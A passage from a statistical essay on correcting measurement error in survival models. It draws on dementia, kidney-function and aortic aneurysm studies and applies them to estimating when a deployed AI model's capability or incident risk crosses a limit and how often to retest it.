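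To see how this affects the date, suppose that the true capabilities and the errors both have a standard deviation of 2 points, which makes λ one half, and that incidents are rare. The analyst fits the model to noisy scores from earlier systems. The company then applies the model to the new system, which it tracks with a test whose error is negligible. The limit is a fixed rate of incidents, and the system's true rate still crosses it at month 7.5.

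| Baseline in use | Estimated crossing, in months |
|---|---|
| True baseline | 15.0 |
| Refitted, earlier systems average 0 throughout | 14.2 |
| Refitted, earlier systems average 5 throughout | 9.2 |
| Refitted, earlier systems average 10 throughout | 4.2 |
| Refitted, earlier systems start at an average of 0 and gain a point a month | 7.1 |

A halved coefficient can therefore make the date seven months late, three months early or nearly right. The date is late if most of the earlier systems were weaker than the limit, which is the more likely case for a company whose new model is its strongest yet.

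The last row shows little harm because the refitted baseline rises with the earlier systems' capability, which makes up for the growth that the small coefficient misses. The baseline can be fitted only up to the last recorded incident, so forecasting a crossing requires an assumption about how it continues. If an analyst assumes that it stays at its month 0 level, the forecast is again 14.2 months.

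The estimate also depends on how the company defines the limit. In the table, the limit is a fixed rate, such as 2% a month. If the company instead sets it at "20 times the estimated hazard of a system scoring zero", the refitted baseline appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The estimate is then 15 months in every row except the last, where it depends on whether the comparison uses the baseline at month 0 or at the current month.

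Correcting γ does not always move the date. Suppose the company has a single score for the new system, from the same noisy test the earlier systems took. Regression calibration doubles the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.4 but halves the score's distance from the average, so their product and the estimated hazard stay the same. The correction matters when the company has several scores for one system or adopts a better test, because the old coefficient is then too small for the new data.

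Combining the corrected coefficient with the uncorrected score would be a mistake. If earlier systems average zero and the new one scores 7.5 on the noisy test, multiplying 7.5 by the corrected coefficient of 0.4 puts its estimated hazard at the limit, which is 20 times the hazard at zero. But systems with that score have an average true capability of only 3.75, and their average hazard is about 5 times the hazard at zero.

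## Dementia and kidney studies: which corrections survive when measurement stops at the event

Philipps and colleagues tested carry-forward and its main corrections on simulated people whose readings stopped at the event. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true γ and can check how much of it each method recovers. The AIDS researchers didn't know the true γ, so they couldn't tell which method came closest to it.

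Each simulated person had an exposure, such as a blood value, that followed a straight line over time, with a starting level and slope that differed between people. Visits came every two years for up to ten years, and every reading contained classical measurement error. The error variance was either equal to the variance of the true starting levels or nine times as large. People's lines spread apart over time, so by year 4 the variance of the true exposure had grown to nine times its starting value. The true γ was 0.2 or 0.4, and events were rare, fairly common or very common.

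Those choices make 12 main scenarios. Another 31 varied the details, for example by including curved trajectories or missed visits. Philipps and colleagues generated 500 datasets of 500 people for each of the 43 scenarios.

| Method | Error in the average estimate of γ |
|---|---|
| Carry-forward | Up to 81% too small |
| Regression calibration, with readings up to the event | Up to 40% too small |
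| Regression calibration, with readings after the event too | Small, except when γ was 0.4 and the measurement error was large |
| Multiple imputation | About 5% when the measurement error was large |
| Joint model | Close to none |

Carry-forward did well only when the error was small, γ was 0.2 and events were not too common. Estimates from multiple imputation and the joint model varied more from one dataset to the next, but they were closer to the truth on average in almost every scenario. Their confidence intervals were sometimes too narrow. With strong association, large error and very common events, the joint model's 95% intervals contained the true value in only 87% of datasets.

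Losses of this size could shift a crossing date substantially. In the earlier example with γ at 0.4 and a known baseline, the hazard reached its limit at month 7.5. An estimate of γ that was 40% too small would put the crossing at month 12.5, and one 81% too small would put it at month 39. Refitting the baseline would change these dates, as it did in that example.

The joint model had an advantage in this comparison because Philipps and colleagues fitted the same model that had generated the data. Calibration and imputation also started from the correct trajectory shape. The results therefore show how well the corrections work when their assumptions hold.

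### Why calibration fails on short records

Regression calibration pulls short records hardest towards the average, which causes trouble when the systems with short records are the ones that had incidents.

Take the earlier example of constant capability, with a 10-point spread and a 7-point test error, and suppose that some systems have an incident after one test, while the rest go on to take four. Calibration keeps 67% of a single score's distance from the average, but 89% of the distance when it has four scores to average. The systems with incidents then look less exceptional than they were. If incidents are rare, the estimate of γ comes out at about

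γ × 0.67 / 0.89 = 0.75γ,

so a true value of 0.07 becomes 0.053. Fewer incidents would not cure this, because the bias comes from the difference in the length of the records.

Readings from after the event remove that difference. If the failed systems also had four scores, both percentages would be 89% and would cancel. Philipps and colleagues found that the bias mostly disappeared when they let measurement continue to year 10 for everyone. It persisted with γ at 0.4 and large errors, probably because calibration still ignores that a person had survived until the day in question. Survival is most informative when the exposure strongly affects the risk and is known only imprecisely.

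In medicine, continuing to measure after the event works only for external exposures, such as air pollution. Body weight measured after a dementia diagnosis can't stand in for what it would have been without the disease. AI developers are better placed because they can keep an exact copy of a model that had an incident and go on testing it in isolation on the original schedule, adding new harnesses as they appear. They would have to test the copy no harder than other models. If the incident taught people a method of attack that didn't exist before, later scores would also reflect that method.

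The alternative is risk-set calibration, which in effect shortens everyone else's record to match that of the person who had the event. Philipps and colleagues left it out because it takes a lot of computation and no standard software was available. Computation would be less of a problem for a set of AI systems with five incidents, which would need only five fits.

### Using the incident to fill in the missing values

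Multiple imputation treats true capability as missing data and fills it in several times with plausible values. The model that produces those values must include whether and when each system had an incident. White and Royston (2009) explain why in *Imputing missing covariate values for the Cox model*, even though it looks circular to use the incident to guess the capability and then the capability to explain the incident.

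Take a covariate that is either 1 or 0, such as whether attackers have a powerful harness for a system. For such a covariate, the Cox model implies that

ln odds(X = 1, given T and D) = ln odds(X = 1) + γD − (exp(γ) − 1) H₀(T).

D is 1 if the system had an incident and 0 if not, T is the time of the incident or the follow-up, and H₀(T) is the cumulative baseline hazard up to T. Suppose a quarter of systems have such a harness at the start, the harness quadruples the hazard, and H₀(T) is 0.1. A system with an incident has a 50% chance of having had the harness, and a system without an incident has a 20% chance.

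An analyst who ignored the incidents would fill in the harness for 25% of both groups. The filled-in values would show no link between harnesses and incidents, which would weaken the link in the whole dataset. When White and Royston simulated a covariate with half its values missing, leaving the outcome out of the imputation roughly halved the estimated coefficient.

For a continuous covariate such as a capability score, they recommend linear regression on the same two quantities. This is an approximation, and it is less accurate when the covariate strongly affects the risk and many subjects have the event.

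Philipps and colleagues adapted the idea to repeated readings by adding two terms to the mixed model for people's trajectories. One is the cumulative hazard at the end of each person's follow-up. The usual way to estimate it, the Nelson–Aalen method, divides the number of events by the number of people still at risk each time an event occurs, and adds up the results. If single AI incidents happened when 40, 36, 30 and 20 systems were at risk, the cumulative hazard after the fourth would be

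1/40 + 1/36 + 1/30 + 1/20 = 0.136.

This term is lower for records that end early, so it allows people with short records to have a different average level from people with long ones. The other term marks the last visit before follow-up ended, in case readings there tend to be higher or lower than expected from the rest of the trajectory.

The analyst then draws a plausible trajectory for each person and fits the Cox model, repeating both steps m times with new draws. The final γ is the average of the m estimates. Its variance is the average variance within a repetition plus (1 + 1/m) times the variance between repetitions. If ten repetitions each have a standard error of 0.020, and their estimates have a variance of 0.0003, the final standard error is 0.027, which is larger than 0.020 because nobody observed the true values.

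The R package *survtd*, by Moreno-Betancur, handles several markers by filling in each one's true value at each event time. It can also run carry-forward and a simple two-stage method on the same data, so users can easily see how much the choice of method changes the results.

Imputation can also keep subjects whom other methods would drop. A standard joint model excludes patients with no readings during follow-up. Murad, Agay and Dankner (2024), in *Imputing missing not-at-random longitudinal marker values in time-to-event analysis*, imputed values for these patients and added an indicator for the group to the imputation model. In simulations of 4,000 diabetic patients, 40% of blood sugar values were missing, and patients with high values missed somewhat more visits. The true coefficient was 1.4. The joint model gave 1.19 on average without imputation, 1.29 with it and 1.31 with complete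 data.

The internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in might have had no score from a scheduled evaluation. Imputing one would require data from similar systems, and one or two cases would provide very little information.

### Body weight and a test of mental speed

Philipps and colleagues also applied the methods to real data from a study of ageing in Bordeaux. The study followed 1,754 people aged 65 or over for up to 17 years, and 434 of them developed dementia. The median participant had four visits.

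All the methods gave almost the same result for body mass index. Each extra unit was associated with about a 4% lower risk of dementia. Body mass index changed little over time and was only weakly associated with dementia, so there was little to correct.

They disagreed about the Trail Making Test, in which people connect numbered circles in order as fast as they can. The score is the number of correct moves per minute.

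| Method | Log hazard ratio per move per minute | Reduction in risk for ten more moves per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward | −0.071 | 51% |
| Regression calibration | −0.088 | 59% |
| Joint model | −0.106 | 65% |
| Multiple imputation | −0.122 | 70% |

The true association is unknown, but the first three methods rank in the same order as in the simulations. The carry-forward estimate was about two thirds the size of the joint model's. Imputation gave a stronger association than the joint model, and the small biases in the simulations don't obviously explain the difference.

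The methods agree about body mass index, but their shared result may still be misleading. Philipps and colleagues suspect that heavier people seem protected because people lose weight in the early stages of dementia, before diagnosis. None of the methods can detect that. Several methods could likewise agree on an AI system's risk because they all use scores with the same shortfall.

People also do better on the Trail Making Test after they have taken it once, so the analysis included an indicator for the first visit. Evaluators of AI models could do the same if their first score for a new model tends to be too low because they have not yet learned how to get it to perform at its best.

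### Kidney function in Berlin

A newer comparison is more favorable to carry-forward and much less favorable to joint models. Heege, Greven and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling longitudinal and time-to-event data*, started from a study of kidney function and survival in 2,069 Berliners over 70. They fitted a joint model to the real data and used the results to simulate 200 datasets of 200 people each for every scenario. Visits were usually 100 weeks apart.

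The study tested how software behaves when data are scarce. Carry-forward always converged, meaning that its repeated calculations settled on an answer. In most scenarios it was only mildly biased, with coverage between 88.5% and 95%, but coverage fell to 6.5% at the highest level of measurement error.

The three joint-model packages performed very differently. JM had large biases and often converged in fewer than half of the datasets. JMbayes2 did well with plenty of data but had trouble with fewer than about 70 events or fewer than two readings per event. With the largest measurement error, it converged in only seven of 200 datasets (3.5%), even though measurement error is one of the main reasons for using a joint model. joineRML converged every time in that scenario and stayed unbiased, but its convergence rate fell as low as 72% in other scenarios.

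*Joint modelling of time-dependent biomarker variability and time-to-event outcomes, a two-step approach* (2026) points to the same difficulty with small samples. It reports satisfactory results for 500 subjects, but JMbayes2 had convergence problems with 100 subjects when each fit was limited to less than half an hour.

Carry-forward, the two-stage method, joineRML and JMbayes2 had similar biases when Heege and colleagues looked only at datasets in which every method converged. The main advantage of the simpler methods in sparse data was that they produced an answer. This is a considerable advantage for an analyst with only one real dataset, although the answer can still be wrong.

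*Joint Models with Multiple Longitudinal Outcomes and a Time-to-Event Outcome* (2018) corrects the two-stage method by reweighting its results to allow for people leaving the study because of the event. In the Berlin simulations this correction increased the bias, and the software never converged when the true association was zero.

JM's failures are puzzling because Philipps and colleagues got nearly unbiased results with the same package. However, their datasets had 500 people each instead of 200, and they replaced the package's optimizer, which searches for the best estimates. Heege and colleagues tried more iterations and a different optimizer, though not the one Philipps and colleagues used, and neither change helped. They also measured time in weeks and noticed that JM was sensitive to the units. JM's poor results are therefore weak evidence against joint models in general.

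The methods also disagreed when there were many events. In the real Berlin data, which contained 1,027 deaths, the coefficient for kidney function was −0.55 with the two-stage method, −0.70 with carry-forward and between −0.89 and −1.07 with the joint models.

### Why carry-forward did better in Berlin

Whether carry-forward works depends on how the measurement error and each person's change between visits compare with the differences between people. Both papers give the variances needed to calculate this. If events are rare, the share of γ that carry-forward recovers is the same covariance ratio as for out-of-date readings, with the error variance added to the denominator. The shares below apply halfway between one visit and the next:

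| Latest reading comes from | Philipps, smaller error | Philipps, larger error | Heege, usual error | Heege, largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 50% | 10% | 87% | 17% |
| Second visit | 100% | 33% | 90% | 19% |
| Third visit | 110% | 61% | 92% | 21% |
| Fourth visit | 110% | 79% | 94% | 24% |

In the Berlin study, the error variance was only 17% of the variance between people's starting levels, after allowing for age. Kidney function also declined at fairly similar rates across people. The standard deviation of their changes over 100 weeks was 18% of the standard deviation of their starting levels. Old readings therefore ranked people almost correctly, and carry-forward underestimated the size of γ by about a tenth. When the error was raised to its highest level, its variance was five times the variance between people, and carry-forward failed badly, much as it did for Philipps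 and colleagues.

In the simulations, the standard deviation of individual changes over two years was 41% larger than that of the starting levels. This did less harm than one might expect, because people's trajectories moved steadily apart, which inflates the estimate of γ, while measurement error shrinks it. With the smaller measurement error, the two effects happened to roughly cancel from the second visit on, which probably explains why carry-forward looked so good in the easiest scenarios.

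The table also explains the 81% loss. When events were very common, many people had theirs before the second visit, and at that stage the larger error would leave only 10% of γ.

Events also changed who remained under observation more in the simulated French population than in Berlin. With γ at 0.4, a person in the French simulation whose exposure was one standard deviation above average at year 4 had 3.3 times the average person's hazard. In Berlin, someone with kidney function one standard deviation below average had 1.3 times the average hazard. People with high exposures therefore left the French simulation quickly. Those who remained were more alike, so the same measurement error hid more of the differences between them.

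A decline shared by all patients added little bias to carry-forward. Heege and colleagues made average kidney function fall up to about 70 times as fast as in the real data, and carry-forward remained only slightly more biased than the two-stage method. All their patients had visits in the same weeks, so the baseline absorbed the shared decline.

The real Berlin data fit this calculation less closely. If −1.07 were the true coefficient and the variances were right, carry-forward should have given about −0.95, but it gave −0.70. Kidney function may drop sharply just before some deaths, which a straight line would miss, or the estimate of −1.07 may be too strong.

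### When the joint model has the wrong shape

Philipps and colleagues always gave the joint model the correct trajectory, but Arisido, Antolini and colleagues (2019) deliberately gave it wrong ones in *Joint model robustness compared with the time-varying covariate Cox model*. For each scenario, they simulated 1,000 datasets of 300 patients with weekly readings for 14 weeks.

The most damaging mistake concerned the baseline hazard. The true baseline rose and then fell, and they fitted joint models that assumed a constant baseline, a Weibull curve (which can only rise, only fall or stay level) or a flexible curve called a spline. With a true coefficient of 0.3, the average errors were:

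| Method | Small measurement error | Large measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model, constant baseline | −39% | −42% |
| Joint model, Weibull baseline | +12% | +15% |
| Joint model, spline baseline | +1% | +1% |
| Carry-forward | −3% | −18% |

Carry-forward did about as well as it had with other baselines, since the Cox procedure makes no assumption about the baseline's shape. A spline solves the joint model's problem if there are enough events to estimate the curve. Five incidents are hardly enough to estimate both a flexible baseline and γ, so somebody with that few might have to choose one of the simple shapes that caused the bias. The joineRML package avoids this choice by leaving the baseline unspecified, but Arisido and colleagues warn that this can make a joint model's standard errors much too small.

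Arisido and colleagues also fitted straight lines to patients whose true trajectories were strongly curved. The average estimate was then 7% to 12% too low. With moderate measurement error, individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.29, about five times what the software reported. A few extreme estimates probably caused most of this, because coverage was still 91%. But an analyst with a single dataset can't tell whether their estimate is one of the extreme ones. The study didn't test sudden jumps, such as those a new harness can cause.

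With large measurement error and a true coefficient of 0.3, going from one reading a week to four reduced the bias from carry-forward only from 19% to 18%. With small error, the bias fell from 2.3% to 0.7%. An AI company with noisy tests would therefore improve its estimate of γ more by making the tests less noisy than by running them more often.

Arisido and colleagues also tested samples as small as 35 patients. At that size, when the true values followed a lopsided distribution, the joint model overestimated the coefficient by 17% to 22%, while carry-forward was within 3% of the truth. With 600 patients, the joint model's bias shrank to about 4% or less. Thirty-five is close to the number of AI systems that anyone could study today, and a few exceptional models could easily make the distribution of their capabilities lopsided.

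### Forty AI systems and five incidents

A hypothetical study of 40 deployed AI systems, each tested three times at six-month intervals, might record five incidents. It would then have 24 scores per incident, far more than the two that JMbayes2 needed in the Berlin simulations. But five incidents is far below the threshold of 70, and 40 systems can have at most 40 first incidents. Heege and colleagues caution that their thresholds apply to the conditions they simulated, so meeting only one of the two gives little reassurance.

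If capability has a standard deviation of 10 points across systems and test error has one of 7, the error variance is about half the variance between systems. That ratio is higher than in Berlin but lower than in both conditions that Philipps and colleagues simulated. Nobody has measured how much growth rates vary between released models. If their standard deviation is one point a month, carry-forward would recover about 67% of γ between the first two tests, 83% between the next two and 96% after the third. If all systems grow at the same rate, it would recover 67% throughout.

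So carry-forward might lose up to a third of γ, or 0.023 if the true value is 0.07. Dividing by 0.67 removes that bias but also magnifies the random error, which is large with so few incidents:

| Incidents | Typical error of the carry-forward estimate | Typical error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| 15 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| 25 | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error, which includes both bias and chance. With fewer than about 15 incidents, the correction makes the estimate worse by this measure, even if the analyst knows exactly how noisy the tests are. A company may still prefer the corrected estimate, because the measure treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, whereas an underestimate usually makes the crossing look later than it is.

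With very few incidents, γ may have no finite estimate. Suppose there are two incidents, each among three systems with true capabilities of 60, 50 and 40. If the strongest system has the incident both times, a larger γ always fits the data better, so the estimate grows without limit. If the true γ is 0.07, this would happen in about a third of such studies.

The same failure, which statisticians call separation, occurs when a category has no events. *Adressing Separation* (Potts, Deutscher and Bergherr, 2026) gives an example with 400 simulated people, 74 of them in a group with no events. The group's true coefficient was −2.5, but an ordinary joint model estimated −19.8, with a standard error of 4,343. An AI study would have this problem if, for example, none of its open-weight models had an incident.

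Their remedy is Firth's correction, which adds a term to the estimating equation:

S(θᵣ) + ½ tr[I(θ)⁻¹ ∂I(θ)/∂θᵣ] = 0.

S is the slope of the log-likelihood, and I measures how much information the data contain. Under separation, S never reaches zero, but the extra term offsets it at a finite value. In the two-incident example, the corrected estimate of γ is 0.15, twice the true value. Potts and colleagues found that the correction greatly reduced the bias under separation and slightly increased it otherwise, by pulling estimates towards zero. Bias was still greater when there were very few events, with or without separation.

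An informative prior goes further by adding outside knowledge about likely values. Suppose experts put γ around 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.03. After five incidents, the corrected estimate would get only 23% of the weight in the combined result, so the experts' guess would largely determine the answer. After 25 incidents, the corrected estimate would get 60%.

Heege and colleagues tried a more informative prior in the scenario with a steep shared decline, and the bias hardly changed. This was a weak test because they centred the prior on −0.5, about half the true coefficient of −1.07, with a standard deviation of 1, so it could not have moved the estimates far in the right direction. They attribute the remaining bias to data that contain too little information to estimate the coefficient well.

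Priors on the other parts of the model are easier to justify because a company can estimate them without any incidents. It can estimate the error of its tests by repeating them with fresh tasks, and learn how quickly capability changes by retesting stored copies of old models. *A Bias-Corrected Two-Stage Approach for Joint Modelling of Multidimensional Longitudinal HRQoL* (2026) similarly fits the trajectories first, then uses the results as informative priors when it estimates the trajectories again along with the hazard. This kept most of the accuracy of a full joint model and made the calculation more stable. A similar method could help with short AI records, but it can't replace the missing evidence about how much capability affects the risk.

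That evidence affects the score limit. Take the earlier case in which a system scoring 50 has a hazard of 1% a month and the highest acceptable hazard is 2%. Suppose the corrected estimate from five incidents is exactly right, at 0.07. Combining it with the experts' prior gives a γ of about 0.055, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.106. The upper end of that interval puts the score limit at about 57. The lower end puts it above 100, the top of the scale, so no possible score would bring the hazard to 2%.

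## Aortic aneurysm screening: setting the next test by the chance of crossing a limit

The aorta is the main artery carrying blood from the heart. In some older people, mostly men, the part in the abdomen swells into an aneurysm, which usually causes no symptoms until it ruptures. Only about one person in five survives. Doctors therefore measure the swelling by ultrasound at intervals and consider surgery once its diameter reaches 55 mm.

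Screening for aortic aneurysms is very close to the problem of dating Heron's crossing. The aneurysm's diameter grows between scans, each scan has an error of a few millimetres, and a rupture ends the record. Doctors also have to decide when to scan again, and their method could work without an estimate of γ.

### Diameter and the risk of rupture

*Joint modelling of longitudinal and time-to-event data* (Sweeting and Thompson, 2011) used records from a British trial that followed men aged 65 to 74 for up to 11 years. At their first scan, 1,122 men had aneurysms of 30 to 54 mm, and 20 of these burst in 5,281 person-years of follow-up. The paper's joint model had the same straight-line form as the one for CD4 counts, with aneurysm diameter in place of the count.

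The comparison of methods used simulated groups of 1,000 similar men, with scans every two years. The average starting diameter was 38.5 mm, average growth was 1.73 mm a year, and the scan error had a standard deviation of 2.8 mm. The true γ was 0.20, so each extra millimetre raised the hazard by 22%.

The last column of the table adds a calculation, based on their average estimates, of when the hazard appears to reach 2% a year for a man with average growth whose exact aortic diameter is known.

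| Method | Average γ | 95% intervals that contain the true γ | Baseline hazard | Date of the 2% crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-forward | 0.186 | 73% | 70% too high | 17 months early |
| Two-stage, updated monthly | 0.191 | 85% | 20% too high | 5 months early |
| Joint model | 0.202 | 95% | 2% too low | 2 weeks late |

Carry-forward shrank the estimate of γ by only 7%, because the men's diameters differed from one another by much more than the scan error. Most of the error in the date came from the baseline, which absorbed the growth since each man's last scan. The two-stage method had an even larger baseline error, 86%, when it updated its predicted diameters only every two years.

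In a second set of simulations, a man's record ended once a scan read 55 mm or more, as records usually do when a patient goes for surgery. The average number of ruptures fell from 81 to 23. Carry-forward then gave a γ of 0.202, the joint model 0.205 and the monthly two-stage method 0.179. The true value is 0.20 in the paper's text but 0.22 in its tables, so the exact biases are unclear. When the true growth accelerated and the fitted lines were straight, carry-forward gave 0.251, which is too high whichever true value is correct. The joint model's estimates stayed between 0.19 and 0.20.

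In the real data, the estimated increase in hazard per millimetre was 26% with carry-forward and 33% with the joint model. Over ten millimetres, those increases multiply the hazard by 10 and 17, respectively.

Sweeting and Thompson also asked whether fast growth is dangerous, and found no clear effect after allowing for diameter. In *Using predictions from a joint model for longitudinal and survival data*, Sweeting (2017) reanalysed the same 1,122 men, with 33 recorded ruptures, using a curved growth trajectory. Each extra millimetre of growth per year raised the hazard of rupture by 78%, while each extra millimetre of diameter raised it by only 9%. Large aneurysms also tend to grow fast, so it is hard to separate the two effects with so few ruptures. An AI developer with five incidents would find it even harder to tell whether high capability or rapid improvement was responsible.

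Forecasts were more stable than these explanations. In Sweeting's comparison, a model using diameter alone correctly ranked the risk in about 91% of pairs in which one man's aneurysm would burst within two years and the other's would not. Adding the growth rate made almost no difference. Neither paper compares these forecasts with carry-forward forecasts, so the joint model's advantage here is in estimating γ and the baseline.

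### From one scan to a probability

Suppose a man's first scan reads 45 mm. The fitted model gives a range of possible diameters for every future date, in four steps.

First, the model corrects the reading for noise. True starting diameters have a variance of 43.5 and the scan error has a variance of 7.84, so about 85% of a reading's distance from the average is real. The best estimate of his true diameter is therefore

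38.5 + 0.85 × (45 − 38.5) = 44.0 mm.

Second, it adjusts his growth rate. Larger aneurysms tend to grow faster, with a covariance of 3.2 between starting diameter and slope in the simulation. His expected growth is

1.73 + (3.2 / 51.34) × 6.5 = 2.1 mm a year,

where 51.34 is the total variance of a first reading.

Third, it works out how uncertain the future diameter is. The variance of growth rates is 1.7, and one scan reveals little about a man's own rate. After t years, the variance of his true diameter is

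v(t) = 6.64 + 0.98t + 1.50t².

The first term is what remains uncertain about his diameter today. The last comes from his unknown growth rate and soon dominates.

Finally, the chance that he is above the limit is the part of this normal distribution beyond 55 mm:

P(t) = 1 − Φ((55 − 44.0 − 2.1t) / √v(t)).

Adding 7.84 to the variance gives the chance that the next scan will read 55 mm or more, whatever the true diameter. Without rounding the intermediate figures, the results are:

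| Years until next scan | Expected true diameter | Chance the true diameter is above 55 mm | Chance the scan reads 55 mm or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.1 mm | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 48.3 mm | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 50.4 mm | 17% | 20% |

The doctor chooses the highest acceptable chance of crossing the limit and reads off the interval. If that chance is 10% for the scan reading, this man should come back within about 2.2 years.

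A patient's earlier scans can change when the next one is due. In an example from Sweeting and Thompson, one man has yearly readings of 30, 35 and 40 mm, and another has 44, 42 and 40 mm. Carry-forward treats them alike because their latest readings match. With the simulation's parameters, the best estimates of their current diameters are about 38 and 43 mm, because the earlier readings were low for the first man and high for the second. To keep the risk of rupture below 1% with confidence, the second man would need to return within one year, even though his aneurysm seems to be shrinking, and the first within two.

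### Why not predict the date itself?

The same model can predict when a man will cross the limit, but Sweeting and Thompson (2012), in *Making predictions from complex longitudinal data*, found these predictions too imprecise to use. For a man with a single reading of 50 mm, the median time to 55 mm was 2.0 years, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 39 years. For a reading of 35 mm, the interval ran from 3.5 years to never. The intervals are this wide because each man's growth rate is so uncertain. The chance that he will cross soon is much easier to estimate, and a doctor can schedule the next appointment from that chance alone.

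They checked these probabilities by predicting readings one to five years ahead. Using only each man's first scan, the model predicted that 17.9% of readings would be 55 mm or more, against 18.5% in the comparison data. This close match is encouraging, but the test was partly circular because the comparison data included readings that the same model had imputed for men who had left the study. These made up 49% of the readings by year five.

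The pull towards the average matters most near the limit. With it, a man at 50 mm had an estimated 8% chance of reading 55 mm or more three months later. Without it for starting diameters, the estimate was 18%. Replacing the straight line with a curve lowered the 8% only to 7%.

### Intervals for crossing and intervals for rupture

A larger project, RESCAN, combined records of 15,475 patients from 18 studies. Thompson, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the growth and rupture rates*, used these records to calculate how long a patient can wait for the next scan before the chance of a reading of 55 mm or more exceeds 10%, and how long before the chance of rupture exceeds 1%.

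| Diameter | Men: 10% chance of crossing | Men: 1% chance of rupture | Women: 10% chance of crossing | Women: 1% chance of rupture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm | 7.4 years | 8.5 years | 6.9 years | 3.5 years |
| 35 mm | 5.0 years | 5.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 40 mm | 3.2 years | 3.5 years | 3.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 45 mm | 1.8 years | 2.2 years | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 50 mm | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 0.7 years | 0.7 years |

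For men at every diameter, limiting the chance of crossing 55 mm requires a shorter interval between scans than limiting the chance of rupture. Women's aneurysms grow at about the same rate but rupture about four times as often, so for most women the risk of rupture requires the shorter interval. A schedule based only on crossing 55 mm would leave many of them waiting too long for their next scan. Similarly, two AI systems with the same capability and growth could need different test intervals if one has far more attackers among its users.

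The 10% and 1% figures came from a discussion with men whose aneurysms were under surveillance. They accepted a fairly high chance of crossing 55 mm because that meant a referral to discuss surgery, not an immediate operation. They all rejected a 5% chance of rupture between scans. In diabetic eye screening, a patient panel also chose the acceptable risks, 1% and 2.5%, according to *Individualised variable-interval risk-based screening for sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy*.

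Thompson and colleagues concluded that men could safely wait several years between scans at 30 to 40 mm, about a year at 40 to 49 mm and six months at 50 to 54 mm. Near the limit, these intervals satisfy the rupture criterion but not the crossing criterion. With the 2011 simulation's parameters, a man whose aorta measures 54 mm has a 19% chance of measuring 55 mm or more on an immediate repeat scan. No interval is short enough to bring that chance below 10%, so he needs a more precise measurement or a decision about treatment.

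British practice remains more cautious. The screening programmes scan men every year if the aneurysm is below 45 mm and every three months if it is 45 to 54 mm, according to *UK AAA screening programmes* (2025). *Monitoring your medium abdominal aortic aneurysm (AAA)* still gave the three-month interval in February 2026. *Pathogenesis, Diagnosis, and Clinical Management of Aortic Aneurysms* lists guideline intervals of three years, one year and six months for the three size bands that RESCAN used.

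Growth rates varied between studies, even with data from thousands of patients. For a man at 50 mm, the average time to a 10% chance of crossing the limit was 0.7 years, but in a new group of patients it could plausibly range from 0.4 to 1.2 years. Smoking and diabetes explained little of this variation. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Growth Rate* (Peypoch, Calsina Juscafresa and colleagues, 2025), a study from Barcelona, estimated that only 1% of men starting at 35 to 40 mm would reach 55 mm within 7.5 years. In the British data, men starting at 35 mm had the same 1% chance after just 2.5 years. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. The Spanish patients were followed for an average of only 2.5 years, so the 7.5-year figure relies heavily on extrapolation.

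### The same rule for a deployed model

An AI company could copy this rule by retesting a model before the chance that it has crossed a limit exceeds a stated level, q. This is an inference from the aneurysm studies, and the company would need to forecast how the model's capability changes after release.

Suppose the company has retested earlier models long after their release. The models' true capabilities at release averaged 40 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the models gained an average of one point a month with a standard deviation of one. Starting capability and growth were unrelated, and the test error is 3 points. The limit is 50 points and q is 10%.

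Heron scores 41 on release day. The chance that its true capability is above 50 reaches 10% after about 3.4 months, so the company should test again by then. The company tests every 120 days, and by the next test the chance is 15%. Heron scores 46 on that test. Recalculated from both scores, the chance is 5% on the day of the test and reaches 10% after 18 days. If the company waits another 120 days, the chance reaches 52%.

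A fixed interval makes the two waits equally long, although the second is far riskier. Under the rule, how long a score stays valid depends on its distance from the limit. The company can apply the rule without waiting for an incident, because it can estimate growth by retesting stored copies of old models.

The rule needs a well-justified limit. Four randomised trials of aneurysms of 40 to 54 mm found no survival benefit from early repair compared with surveillance. No comparable trials support a limit of 50 on Heron's test.

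The right q depends on what happens if the company is late. A q of 10% might be acceptable if the limit only calls for a deeper assessment, but not if a model above it could help someone make a pathogen. The people at risk chose the acceptable level of risk for aneurysms, while an AI company would be choosing it for others. The overall risk also grows with the number of models. If a company has ten models, each with an independent 10% chance of being above the limit, there is a 65% chance that at least one is.

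### A few models instead of thousands of patients

In the British trial, the standard deviation of growth rates was 1.74 mm a year, with a standard error of 0.06. A company that had retested five old models would have a much less precise estimate. If the models' growth rates had a standard deviation of one point a month, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.6 to 2.9, even with perfect tests. Heron's first testing interval would then be 4.2 months at the low end of that range and 1.7 months at the high end.

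That range is wide but usable if the company plans for the short end. Thompson and colleagues did something similar when they shortened their intervals to allow for a new group of patients with faster growth. A new generation of AI models may differ from the last one in the same way, and the company can't tell from five old models how large the difference would be.

The company also couldn't easily tell whether its probabilities were right. Suppose it runs ten tests, each time waiting until the calculated chance of a crossing is 10%, but the true chance is 25% each time. It would still have about a 53% chance of finding two or fewer crossings, which would look consistent with 10%.

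### Sudden jumps

Aneurysms usually grow slowly enough that a straight line forecasts their size well over a year or two. For an AI model, the calculation should also include the chance that a new harness causes a jump large enough to cross the limit by itself. If such jumps occur at random at a rate of r per month, the chance of at least one within t months is 1 − exp(−rt).

| Jumps large enough to cross the limit | Heron's first interval, q = 10% | Interval from jumps alone, q = 1% |
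|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 months | No limit |
| One every three years | 2.4 months | 11 days |
| One a year | 1.2 months | 4 days |

With q at 10%, a company could still meet the rule by testing every month or two, but at 1% it would have to test every few days, which is hardly possible for a full assessment. Without data on how often such jumps happen, a company can't yet choose confidently between the rows.

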